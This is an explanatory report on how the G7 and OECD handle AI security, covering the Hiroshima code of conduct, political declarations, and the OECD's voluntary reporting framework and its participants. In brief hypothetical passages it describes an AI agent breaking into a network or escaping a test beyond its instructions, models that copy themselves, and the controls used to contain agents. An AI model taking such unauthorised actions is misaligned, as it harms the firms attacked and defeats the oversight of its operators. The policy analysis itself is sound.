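# The G7 and the OECD in international AI security: commitments, incident reporting and the role of the United States

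## What the G7 and the OECD are, and what they can do about AI

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal forum where the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States co-ordinate their policies. The European Union also takes part. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a treaty organisation of 38 countries, including all seven G7 countries, and is based in Paris. Its staff collect data, compare government policies and draft common standards. The OECD has worked on artificial intelligence since 2016. The G7 turned to the most advanced AI systems in 2023, when it began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency. This process produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop such systems.

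The G7 and the OECD both consider AI's effects on growth, jobs and skills as well as its dangers. AI security means protection against people who misuse AI systems, attacks on the systems, and harmful actions that the systems take without authorisation. Official work often covers only part of this. In May 2026, for instance, the G7 (2026) published a list of the minimum elements for an inventory of an AI system's components. It is meant to help people find vulnerabilities quickly, which is far more relevant to attacks than to misuse. Much of the recent debate is about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

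### The G7: an informal group with a rotating chair

After the first oil crisis, France proposed the group that became the G7. Six countries attended the first summit, which France hosted at Rambouillet in 1975. Canada joined a year later and the European Commission in 1977. Russia took part from the late 1990s until the others excluded it in 2014. According to the French foreign ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), the group has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members".

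The G7 presidency passes to another country every calendar year and does the work that a secretariat would do elsewhere. The country holding it hosts the summit, organises the meetings of ministers and officials, supplies the resources and decides which outside countries to invite. France holds the presidency in 2026 and the United States takes over in 2027. The EU attends every summit but never presides because, as Malay Mail (2026) explains, it is a bloc and not a single nation.

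The chair also sets the agenda, so the G7's focus within AI has shifted from one chair to the next. In 2024, Italy worked on ways to monitor the code of conduct. In 2025, the G7 leaders' statement on AI under Canada was about prosperity, particularly getting small and medium-sized firms to adopt the technology. In 2026, France raised the security of frontier models with the digital ministers. No rule requires a new chair to continue the last one's work. According to the online archive G7 G20 Documents, the group has no procedural guidelines and usually decides by consensus, so one reluctant government can normally hold up anything that all seven would have to adopt together.

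Below the leaders, the French presidency runs seven ministerial tracks (foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital, environment and home affairs) and almost 60 working groups. Leaders usually choose a question and hand it to officials who already meet. They did this with AI at the Évian summit in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, they said in a joint statement that they would task finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts with assessing how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. AI security has no track of its own, and the officials who deal with it are spread across several.

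The G7 has no formal powers and mainly co-ordinates policy and exchanges views, according to *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a report on the summit in the Danish newspaper B.T. A G7 text cannot oblige a company to report a break-in or hand over its test results. Only national law, or EU law within the Union, can do that.

The G7 is an informal group without a treaty, but it can set up lasting mechanisms, even for sensitive material, if its members want them. The French foreign ministry credits it with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which aims to stop money laundering and now assesses whether countries take effective action. The ministry also lists a mechanism, begun under Canada's presidency in 2025, through which members exchange intelligence on transnational repression, meaning states' persecution of people beyond their own borders. France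 currently chairs the G7, so the ministry has reason to be generous about the group's record.

### Declarations and chair's statements

G7 documents differ in who has agreed to them. A declaration is a text that all the members have agreed to. The G7 (2026) digital ministers' declaration, issued in Paris on 29 May, opens with "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers", and each government that took part can later expect the others to remind it of what it agreed to. A chair's statement is a summary that the presidency issues on its own authority.

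The same ministers met again online on 20 October 2026, with the United States taking part, and this time the text on AI security was a chair's statement. The Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) closely follows the Japanese government's provisional translation of the statement. In it, the French presidency, rather than the members as a group, recognises the risks of frontier models as global by nature. The members "were able to consider" several ways to strengthen co-ordination, including a dedicated high-level group. They did not set up the group, and the statement does not identify which members favoured it.

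A chair's statement lets the presidency publish without negotiating every line, and no single member can block it. But it commits nobody except, loosely, the government that wrote it, and a reader cannot tell from it how much the members agreed. Neither a chair's statement nor a declaration is law, but only a declaration is evidence that the United States, or any other member, accepted the wording.

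### The OECD: a treaty, a staff and a rule of consent

The OECD is based on a treaty from December 1960. The OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) gives every member a seat on a Council, which can make decisions that bind the members and recommendations that do not. Both require the mutual agreement of all members. Each member has one vote, but the South Korean foreign ministry's *The OECD's Structure* describes the Council as working by consensus.

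An OECD member that dislikes a proposal can object, which blocks it, or abstain, in which case it takes effect for every member except the abstainer. A government that wants no part in an OECD standard on AI can therefore stay out without blocking it for the other 37.

Under Article 3 the members also agree to keep each other informed and to give the organisation the information it needs for its tasks. The article ties this duty to the aims of the Convention, which are economic growth, financial stability, development and trade. A government could therefore easily argue that the treaty does not require it to share the details of an AI security breach.

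Unlike the G7, the OECD has a permanent staff, with more than 3,500 employees who serve over 300 committees and other specialist bodies. The OECD Convention forbids them to seek or take instructions from any government, which makes the organisation a more plausible collector of company information than a single government's office would be. The Digital Policy Committee and its Working Party on AI Governance, which dates from 2022, are responsible for AI.

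The two organisations have settled into a division of labour in which the G7 requests work and the OECD drafts texts, collects information and analyses it. The OECD says it provides evidence, data and expertise at the invitation of G7 presidencies, and its Secretary-General attends the leaders' summit. In Montréal in December 2025, G7 ministers welcomed the OECD as their "knowledge partner" (G7, 2025).

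Monitoring of the G7's code of conduct began with such a request. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) traces the request to a ministers' declaration at Trento in March 2024, after which a G7 working group called on the OECD to develop ways of monitoring how organisations apply the code. The OECD formed a task force with organisations that would have to answer the questions, as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* records, ran a pilot and then opened a public questionnaire. Italy held the presidency when the G7 made the request. The questionnaire opened in February 2025, under Canada's presidency, and a revised version is in use under France's, as 春夏冬 reports. Handing a task to the OECD is probably the surest way for a G7 chair to keep the work going after its presidency ends in December, but the OECD can collect only the information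 that companies and governments choose to give it.

### The OECD AI Principles and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD's main text on AI is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually known as the OECD AI Principles. The OECD calls it the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations to governments. The Council updated the text's definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the text more widely in May 2024, partly because of generative AI. Countries outside the OECD may adhere to it, and the G20, a larger forum that includes China, drew its own AI principles from it in 2019.

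Two of the principles bear directly on security. Under one of them, Principle 1.4 on robustness, security and safety, AI systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk throughout their life, both in normal use and under "foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that shows "undesired behaviour". Together, these clauses cover all of AI security, including harmful actions that nobody told the system to take. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* links security and safety because weak digital security can make a connected car or home appliance dangerous.

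Under Principle 1.5, on accountability, those who build and run AI systems should manage risk at every stage and ensure traceability. This means keeping track of the data, processes and decisions behind a system so that somebody can later analyse its outputs and answer an inquiry. A developer that took this seriously would have most of what an investigator needs after a break-in. But the principle does not specify who may inquire, whom the developer should tell when something goes wrong, or how soon. Under Recommendation 2.5, on international co-operation, governments should share "AI knowledge", which covers data, code, research and know-how, including what is needed to manage risks. The recommendation does not mention incidents.

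The text is a Recommendation, so it is not legally binding. The OECD calls it a political commitment and expects adherents to do their best to implement it. Under the Convention, the Council could in theory have adopted a binding Decision instead. That would have bound governments but not companies, and each government only after it had followed its own constitutional procedures.

A wider group of countries now works from the same principles. Fifteen founding members launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2020 to promote responsible AI with the help of outside experts. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI work and kept its name. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists 46 member countries plus the EU, and more than 500 experts contribute. India, Brazil and Singapore belong to GPAI without being OECD members, and Malta and Saudi Arabia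 joined in February 2026. Members participate as equals and admit new members by consensus. New members must adhere to the OECD AI Principles and pay €20,000 a year.

GPAI spreads the OECD's ideas more widely than the G7 could, and it is the natural place to promote a standard once one exists. It is poorly suited to security work in the stricter sense, because its plenary, the main working body, meets only twice a year, and businesses and civil society groups attend as observers. Few governments would discuss an unfixed vulnerability in that setting.

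### Four kinds of information

Governments want co-operation on AI security to improve their situational awareness and incident response. Situational awareness is a government's current knowledge of what AI systems can do, what has gone wrong and what may go wrong next. Incident response means containing an incident once it is detected, warning others, investigating and recovering. The OECD uses "AI incident" to mean an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm. Four kinds of information serve these purposes, and some are easier to share between governments than others.

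| Kind | What it contains | Who normally holds it | How sensitive it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company practices | How a developer assesses, protects and releases its models | The developer | Low; a company can publish most of it |
| Test results | What a particular model can do, for example in hacking or biology, and how well its safeguards hold | The developer, outside evaluators, and government testers such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Medium to high; trade secrets, and national security where the capability is dangerous |
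| Incident reports | What happened, to whom, through which system and why | The developer and the victim, then any authority they inform | High while the weakness remains open or lawyers are involved; lower afterwards |
| Urgent warnings | Signs of an attack or failure in progress, and how to block it | Whoever detects it first: a company's security team, a victim, or a cyber or intelligence agency | Usually the highest, but often only for hours or days |

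Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a firm's network. In the first hours, other firms need a warning that lists the accounts and addresses the agent is using. A week later, that warning may be worth very little. The incident report takes longer, because somebody has to establish whether a person directed the agent or it went beyond its instructions. Testers may then check whether other models would do the same. Finally, the developer changes its procedures and describes the change publicly. A government that received only this public description would learn about the company, but months too late to protect anyone from that agent.

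Companies have reasons to advertise good practices but fewer reasons to disclose their own failures. A government that discovers a dangerous capability through its own tests may also prefer not to tell other countries. Sharing this kind of information depends partly on trust, which tends to be harder to build in a group with more members.

Neither body suits all four kinds. The OECD has permanent staff and is used to publishing, so it is well placed to gather company practices and to put incident reports into a comparable form once the danger has passed. The G7 is small enough to discuss test results confidentially, if the governments that hold them are willing. Urgent warnings are the hardest to handle, because someone must be on duty at all hours to receive them and the G7 has no office of its own. The most likely recipients are the national cyber agencies, which already meet in the G7's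 Cybersecurity Working Group.

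## What G7 governments have agreed on AI security since 2023

Since 2023 the G7 governments have agreed one detailed text on how developers should keep advanced AI secure, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Most of their later texts refer to it. The G7 published the code on 30 October 2023, according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), and the digital ministers endorsed it a month later as part of a wider package of AI principles. Habuka and Socol de la Osa call this "a promising signal of international alignment" in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

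### The 2023 code of conduct

The code is for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including generative AI and foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. It contains no threshold of computing power or capability, so each developer decides for itself whether it belongs. Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups may all endorse it. In brief, the 11 actions are to:

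1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release;
2. find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release;
3. report publicly on what systems can do, their limits and their appropriate uses;
4. work towards sharing information and reporting incidents;
5. adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management;
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders;
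7. develop ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks;
8. prioritise research on reducing risks;
9. prioritise AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. help to develop and adopt international technical standards;
11. manage the quality of data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Actions 1, 2, 4 and 6 bear most directly on security.

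Under Action 1, a developer should have both its own staff and independent outsiders test its systems at several points, especially before putting them on the market. One method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave or to defeat its protections. The developer should run the tests in secure environments and document them. The G7 lists seven kinds of risk to consider, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

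The G7 code does not define a test result bad enough to stop a release. A developer could find that its model helps amateurs make a weapon, record this, add a safeguard of unknown strength, release the model, and still claim to have followed Action 1. The closest thing to a limit is the preamble, which rules out systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but each developer judges what is substantial. The code also does not specify how independent outside testers must be, and it gives government testers no right to see a model. Under Action 3, developers should publish details of their evaluations and the results of red-teaming, but only for "significant" releases, a term the G7 did not define.

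Under Action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse after release, and act on what they find. The G7 also encourages them to keep records of reported incidents and to consider paying outsiders who discover weaknesses. The code does not define an incident, and it sets no deadline for fixes and no minimum period for keeping records. It also does not address models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can be downloaded by anyone, although developers cannot monitor copies that run on other people's computers.

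Action 2 applies only from deployment onward, so it would not cover an AI agent that broke out of a test before release. Action 1 covers risks during development but contains nothing about recording or reporting incidents.

Action 4 matters most to other governments, but it is the most loosely worded of the four. Developers should "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents among themselves and with governments, civil society and academia. The G7 was more specific about what they might share, listing evaluation reports and information on security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get around safeguards. This would cover most of the test results and incident reports a government could want.

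Under the action, developers should share this information with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate". The G7 did not name an authority in any country, set a deadline or define how serious an event must be before a developer reports it. It also created no confidential reporting channel and no protection for companies that fear a lawsuit over what they admit. The action expressly protects only intellectual property. If somebody used a company's model to break into a hospital, the company could arguably comply with the text by telling its home government the same night, publishing an article about it a year later, or deciding that telling anyone would be inappropriate.

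Action 6, on theft and attack, is more practical. Under it, developers should protect their model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, and keep the weights in a secure environment with limited access. They should also have a process for handling vulnerabilities, review their security regularly and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal or leak. The G7 was worried about both "unsanctioned release" and "unauthorized access".

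Under Action 6, protection should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". Safeguards against insiders should be consistent with how the company guards its most valuable trade secrets, so the standard depends partly on the company's own practices. The code does not specify which attackers developers should prepare for, although protection that stops a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service. It requires no outside audit, and Action 6 contains no provision for a company to tell anyone if its weights are stolen. The controls mainly address threats from people. Secure storage might also help contain a model that tries to reach systems outside its own, but Action 6 does not mention that danger.

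The governments made one promise of their own in the code, to develop proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms" that would help organisations stay accountable. They intended the code as a stopgap for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". They called it a "living document" and said they would update it as necessary, but the Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement* page, which the Japanese government hosts, still has the 2023 wording.

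### Italy's presidency: monitoring and a brand

At Trento on 15 March 2024, the G7 ministers for industry, technology and digital affairs said they "remain committed" to advancing the Hiroshima process and "look forward to" developing the promised ways to monitor how organisations apply its code. Monitoring would cover only organisations that commit to the code voluntarily. The ministers repeated the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy", from the code's opening sentence, throughout their declaration, and said they wanted a balance between innovation and "appropriate guardrails". They added nothing on security to the code, such as a new risk, test or reporting channel.

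The leaders met in Apulia that June. In their communiqué, which the Prime Minister of Canada also published, they promised to "develop a brand to support the implementation" of the code. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G7 Apulia Declaration including measures regarding artificial intelligence*, they also committed to deeper co-ordination between their institutes. The United Kingdom, the United States and Japan had all recently set up AI safety institutes. Co-ordination between them could have been more useful for security than the brand, because such institutes can hold test results that a company has not published, but the leaders' commitment to co-ordinate did not require the institutes to share those results.

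The OECD piloted the reporting questionnaire from 19 July to 6 September, before the digital ministers met again at Cernobbio on 15 October. According to the G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024), the ministers "discussed" the findings and aimed to advance the questionnaire by the end of the year. They were still working "towards developing a brand" to identify organisations that take part in the reporting framework. Customers would have learned little from the brand about how secure a company was, because a company could earn it by describing its security, whether good or bad.

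Italy's presidency turned one promise from 2023 into a working mechanism, which later presidencies kept. The presidency did not define any of the terms that the code had left undefined.

### Canada's presidency: adoption first

In June 2025 the leaders met at Kananaskis, Canada, and issued a statement on AI for prosperity. It dropped "safe" from the usual formula and referred to "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" (G7, 2025). The older wording survives only in the name of a 2024 plan for AI at work. The content also changed. The leaders committed to speeding up the use of AI in government, helping small firms adopt it, dealing with its demand for energy and working with developing countries. They did not mention weapons, hacking, testing before release or incidents. The code appears mainly as a way to "foster trust", and the leaders' only task concerning the OECD questionnaire was to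 "raise awareness" of it.

Digital matters made up 47% of all the commitments in the G7 leaders' Kananaskis declarations, according to Bitter (2026) in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. Critics objected to which digital matters the leaders chose. Shamir and Khullar (2025) wrote in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that governance of the leading models was "mostly absent" from the discussions. They found the omission notable because the G7 had pioneered the voluntary guidelines that leading companies had agreed to report on, and they saw it as part of a wider shift in how governments approached AI.

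A reply can be drawn from the statement, in which the leaders wrote that "trust remains essential" as adoption speeds up, especially for smaller firms that have to reassure their customers, and promised to turn shared principles into practical tools. On this view, the members still agreed on adoption and trust, although they had never agreed on how to regulate AI and had already acknowledged at Trento that their policies "may vary". Adoption and trust are also compatible aims, since few firms would want to adopt a system they thought insecure.

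This is a reasonable defence of the statement as a whole, but it does not address the complaint about frontier models, on which Shamir and Khullar seem right. Governments cannot use a toolkit that helps small firms choose a chatbot to find out whether a new model can break into their power grids. At best, the leaders at Kananaskis contributed to security only by keeping the questionnaire going.

The G7 ministers' declaration from Montréal in December 2025 was similar. The ministers "recognize the role" of the questionnaire in building users' trust and, in mild terms, "encourage the OECD to explore opportunities to facilitate participation" by publishing guidance that helps people understand the companies' reports. They had also published a toolkit for small firms, as the leaders had asked. The declaration gave far more space to security in its passages on supply chains, semiconductors, research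 and connected devices such as routers and cameras, but none of these set out protections for AI models.

### Paris, May 2026: misuse returns to the text

France brought AI security back to the G7 agenda when the digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, with secure AI as the first of their four priorities. The ministers recognised that AI systems may have design flaws and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and that malicious actors may misuse AI for cyber attacks and to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". Neither the Kananaskis statement nor the Montréal declaration had contained anything so specific.

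The Paris list is still shorter than the one in the code, omitting nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves. The section, titled "Promoting Secure AI", covers flaws, attacks and misuse, but not harmful actions that an AI system takes without authorisation, unless one stretches "design flaws" to include them. The declaration mentions AI agents only in the title of a French policy paper, which the ministers "note" in a passage about energy and resources. The UK government's short public notice, *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), lists "AI safety" as the first topic, but in the declaration itself the ministers use the word "safety" only when writing about children online.

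The ministers mostly refer to work already done. They "acknowledge" the Hiroshima process and "commend" the revised questionnaire. Their one new commitment on security is to "initiate discussions" on making AI risk assessments easier to understand and compare. These discussions would involve the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies that test AI.

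If British and Japanese testers measured a model's hacking ability in comparable ways, each government could rely on the other's result without repeating the work, and both would notice sooner if a new model was much more dangerous than the last. The ministers also wrote that governments must be "equipped with an understanding of advanced AI", which is close to saying they need better situational awareness. But they agreed to discuss assessment methods, not to exchange results.

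The United States accepted all of this, although Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* attributes the weaker text on the sustainability of data centres to American reservations. The final text still included the passage on misuse, so in May 2026 the United States was willing to endorse the statement that criminals or terrorists could use AI for cyber attacks and dangerous weapons.

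### Évian, June 2026: a request to share information

The leaders met at Évian less than three weeks later. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, listed nine statements that they had adopted unanimously, on subjects from cancer to critical minerals. None was about AI alone. The main text on frontier models is a single paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), and it contains three requests:

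- The leaders "ask" finance ministers and central bank governors "to further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector.
- They "ask" the G7 cyber expert group, which works on cyber risks to finance, "to, as appropriate, enhance information sharing and identify best practices".
- They "encourage further dialogue" between cybersecurity agencies and relevant institutions "in existing G7 groups".

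This is softer than the assessment that The Straits Times reported, because the finance officials only have to keep talking.

The second request still adds something new, because the code left information sharing mainly to companies. At Évian the leaders asked a standing group of officials to do it, citing the rapid progress of frontier models. The request does not specify what information the group should share, with whom or how quickly, and it applies to only one sector. The phrase "existing G7 groups" also suggests that the leaders did not intend to create a new body.

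The G7 leaders did set a timetable in another text from Évian, on protecting children online, which asked their ministers to meet regularly and assess progress by the end of the year. They also supported "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. This phrase concerns only the effect of AI on children's safety, but Bitter quotes it as if the leaders had agreed it for AI in general, which would have been a major step for security. Still, it shows that the seven governments can agree in principle on independent evaluation of AI models when they all want to be seen to act on the danger.

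In his closing remarks, Macron said the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information on cyber security, and that ministers would finalise the work in September. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models. The growth statement mentions neither the platform nor the scheme. Macron may well have described the general view at the meeting, but the other governments did not commit themselves to it in that statement.

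### The Friends Group

Japan has meanwhile gathered support for the code outside the G7. In May 2024, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for countries that support the aims of the process. By August 2026, the group included the EU and 69 countries, nearly twice as many countries as belong to the OECD.

Joining the group commits a country to very little, which probably explains why the group could grow so fast. Membership is voluntary and signals political support. The code's 11 actions are for organisations, and the only sentence about what states "must" do concerns duties they already have under human rights law. A new member therefore does not have to pass a law, test a model or report an incident.

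The G7 has treated the group more as a development project than as a security arrangement. At Kananaskis, the leaders listed it among the initiatives they would use to help emerging and developing economies gain access to AI. In Paris, the ministers welcomed its expansion among developing countries and its Action Plan 2026, announced that March. They attached no money or deadline to the plan and gave it no part in the planned discussions on risk assessment. The group is likely to be most useful for security in promoting the code to developers whom the G7 governments cannot easily influence themselves.

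### What the texts bind anyone to do

These texts, like all G7 texts, do not oblige a company to test a model, protect its weights or report an incident. The code is "voluntary guidance", but a company that endorses it makes a public promise. Customers and journalists can hold the company to that promise, and in some countries a consumer protection agency might treat a false claim to follow the code as deceptive.

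The governments have made only political commitments, and an outsider could check only a few of them. They promised monitoring tools, and the OECD questionnaire fulfils that promise. They also promised a brand, but the Kananaskis, Montréal and Paris texts do not mention it. The Paris discussions on comparing risk assessments should begin before France's presidency ends in December 2026. At Évian, the leaders set no deadline for the cyber expert group to make improvements.

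Two groups of outside experts have suggested ways to make the commitments firmer. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the network of think tanks that advises the G7, recommends adding common risk indicators and peer review to the Hiroshima process. Readers can currently learn that two companies both test for hacking ability, but a common indicator could show which company's model is more dangerous. At Évian, AI executives offered to work with the G7 on common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* later argued that the leaders should accept if governments and civil society took part and the resulting standards were enforceable.

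Peer review would be much easier to start than enforceable standards, because the G7 could begin it without new legislation and follow the precedent of the Financial Action Task Force. It would put more pressure on companies and governments that care about their reputation than on those that do not. Enforceable standards could bind the others too, but each country would need a law to enforce them, and G7 governments have not promised in any of the agreed texts to pass one.

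## How companies report to the OECD under the Hiroshima code

The Hiroshima reporting framework is the OECD's public questionnaire on how organisations apply the G7's code of conduct. It mostly collects information about company practices, and the OECD has a separate form for describing individual incidents.

### From the 2024 pilot to version 2.0

The OECD tested a first version of the reporting framework in the summer of 2024 with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. It launched the framework on 7 February 2025 and expected the first reports by 15 April. Version 1 had 39 questions, most of them open, and no page limit.

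The unstructured form made the answers hard to compare. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Some answered as developers and others as users of somebody else's system. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, Hersey (2025) also attributed the wide variation partly to the form's lack of structure.

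Bogen and colleagues recommended mixing structured and open questions, and making clear which questions apply to which kind of organisation. The OECD did both in version 2.0, which it launched in Paris on 28 May 2026 after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Many questions now start with tick boxes, followed by space for an explanation. Respondents first state whether they develop models, build applications on top of them or use AI systems, and a label on each question shows which roles it applies to. Version 2.0 also adds questions on AI agents.

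The OECD (2026) particularly wanted to attract small and medium-sized firms. Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said the simpler process would support them, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). Bogen and colleagues say small firms had struggled with version 1 because they had few staff to spare and often could not see how their suppliers had built the underlying models.

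### How an organisation reports

An organisation may report if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. A developer based anywhere else cannot take part, however capable its models are. Within the eligible jurisdictions, the framework is open to almost anyone who works with AI, including a South Korean preparatory school that has reported under both versions.

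The questionnaire has seven themes, which together cover the code's 11 actions:

1. identifying and evaluating risks;
2. managing risks and securing information;
3. reporting publicly on AI systems;
4. governing the organisation and managing incidents;
5. labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin;
6. research and investment;
7. advancing human and global interests.

The organisation fills in the form online and attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. It must leave out anything confidential, proprietary or otherwise sensitive, because the OECD publishes every report in full under the organisation's name. This rule excludes much of what a security agency would most want to know, such as an unfixed vulnerability or the details of a dangerous capability.

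The OECD does very little checking. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff verify that the organisation is based in an eligible place, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. A broader disclaimer beside the OECD's list of published reports states that the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publication. The OECD would publish a company's claim that only a handful of people could access its model weights even if half its engineers could.

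An organisation that completes the form and commits to the code appears on the OECD's website under the "HAIP Brand" (Hiroshima AI Process). This seems to be the brand that the G7 leaders promised in Apulia in 2024. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) pointed out at the launch that a listing does not endorse the organisation's practices or AI systems, or certify that it follows the code.

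Under the pilot rules, the OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page if it gave inaccurate information, acted in a way that contradicts its report or failed to report for more than a year. But OECD staff do not check the substance of reports, so a journalist, customer or former employee would probably have to discover a contradiction first.

Under the same rules, the OECD may request supporting information that it does not publish, or ask for an additional submission between yearly reports. An organisation that ignores a request for an additional submission also risks removal. The OECD could use such a request after a serious incident to ask a developer what it had changed.

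The pilot rules require organisations to submit a new report at least every 12 months, although the OECD only "invited" yearly updates when it launched version 2.0. Organisations submitted the first 31 reports under the new version between June and September 2026, and the OECD dates all of them 2 October in its list. A company that reported in June therefore waited about three months for publication and could leave its description unchanged until the following summer.

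The OECD then analyses the reports as a group. Its first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, appeared in September 2025 and covered 20 organisations. The OECD originally set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for the next one, but will now include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027, according to its November 2026 blog post *Inside AI risk management*.

### What the OECD asks about security and incidents

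The questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* are often more specific than the code. For example, the OECD now asks each organisation how it decides that a severe risk is "unreasonable", who has the authority to release a model, and what evidence and safeguards that person needs. An organisation without formal thresholds may describe how it makes the decision instead.

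On model security, a company can tick boxes to report that it limits access to its most valuable AI assets, stores model weights in a controlled environment, uses specialised secure hardware, logs access and requires confidentiality agreements. Other boxes cover measures against insider threats, including vetting staff, watching for suspicious activity and escalating concerns. A company can also state that its contracts leave these tasks to a supplier, which is probably true of many small firms.

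The section on testing partly fills the code's gap on AI agents that break out of tests. The OECD asks whether developers isolate their test environments, cut them off from outside networks or restrict them to a list of permitted websites. It also asks whether developers disable or simulate high-impact capabilities during a test. When an agent is being tested on hacking, these controls affect whether it could reach a real company's network.

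Organisations that build or use agents must also indicate how they control those agents. The choices include limiting the tools an agent can use, requiring human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring for unusual behaviour and logging what the agent does. Organisations can also tick "not currently implemented", which is useful because it lets them admit a gap without writing a paragraph about it.

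The OECD asks whether the organisation can receive reports of risks, incidents and vulnerabilities from outsiders or share its own. The organisation marks which groups can use these reporting channels, such as public authorities, industry partners, users and researchers, and whether they have access permanently or only when relevant. It also describes what type of information it shares. The OECD later asks whether the organisation documents the steps it takes after an incident and how it keeps the records. Explaining when it must report an incident to senior leaders or outsiders is optional.

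All of these questions concern procedures. The OECD does not ask how many incidents a company had, which systems they involved, whom the company told or how long it took to tell them. A developer that suffered ten serious break-ins in a year could tick the same boxes as one that suffered none. Similarly, a company can truthfully tick the box for storing weights securely whether its defences are strong or weak.

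### Who has reported

Nineteen organisations reported in the first round. Their answers were published in April 2025, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The total reached 25 by the end of that year. Under version 2.0, the OECD published 31 reports in October 2026 and four more in November.

Nine of those 31 organisations are from France, seven from Japan, six from the United States and four from Canada. Germany, India, Luxembourg, Romania and South Korea have one each. No French organisation reported in 2025, so France probably used its presidency to recruit French organisations. Japan had the most participants in the first round. No organisation from Italy or the United Kingdom has reported under either version, even though Italy held the presidency when the G7 asked for the framework.

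When the OECD launched version 2.0, more than 50 organisations had promised to report under it, but only about 20 of them had published a report by the end of November. Some of the others may be waiting for the January deadline.

For AI security, whether the developers of the most capable models report matters far more than how many organisations report in total. The table shows which of the better-known model developers were on the OECD's list on 30 November 2026.

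| Developer | Reported in 2025 (version 1) | Reported in 2026 (version 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | No |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

Amazon and Mistral AI had pledged to report under version 2.0. Meta, xAI and Anthropic had not pledged, but Anthropic reported anyway.

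The framework therefore covers several of the leading American developers but leaves out two important ones, Meta and xAI. Both may have good security and may describe it elsewhere, but government officials cannot use the OECD framework to compare their practices with OpenAI's.

### What the reports contain

The OECD (2025) concluded from the first round of reporting that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. Many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and tools that use AI to help people understand how a model behaves. Larger technology firms tended to be more advanced.

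Bogen and colleagues were more sceptical about how much a reader could learn from the same material. Most answers were high-level and hard to verify. Organisations described their red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were still piloting. This distinction matters a great deal for security because planned controls do not yet provide protection.

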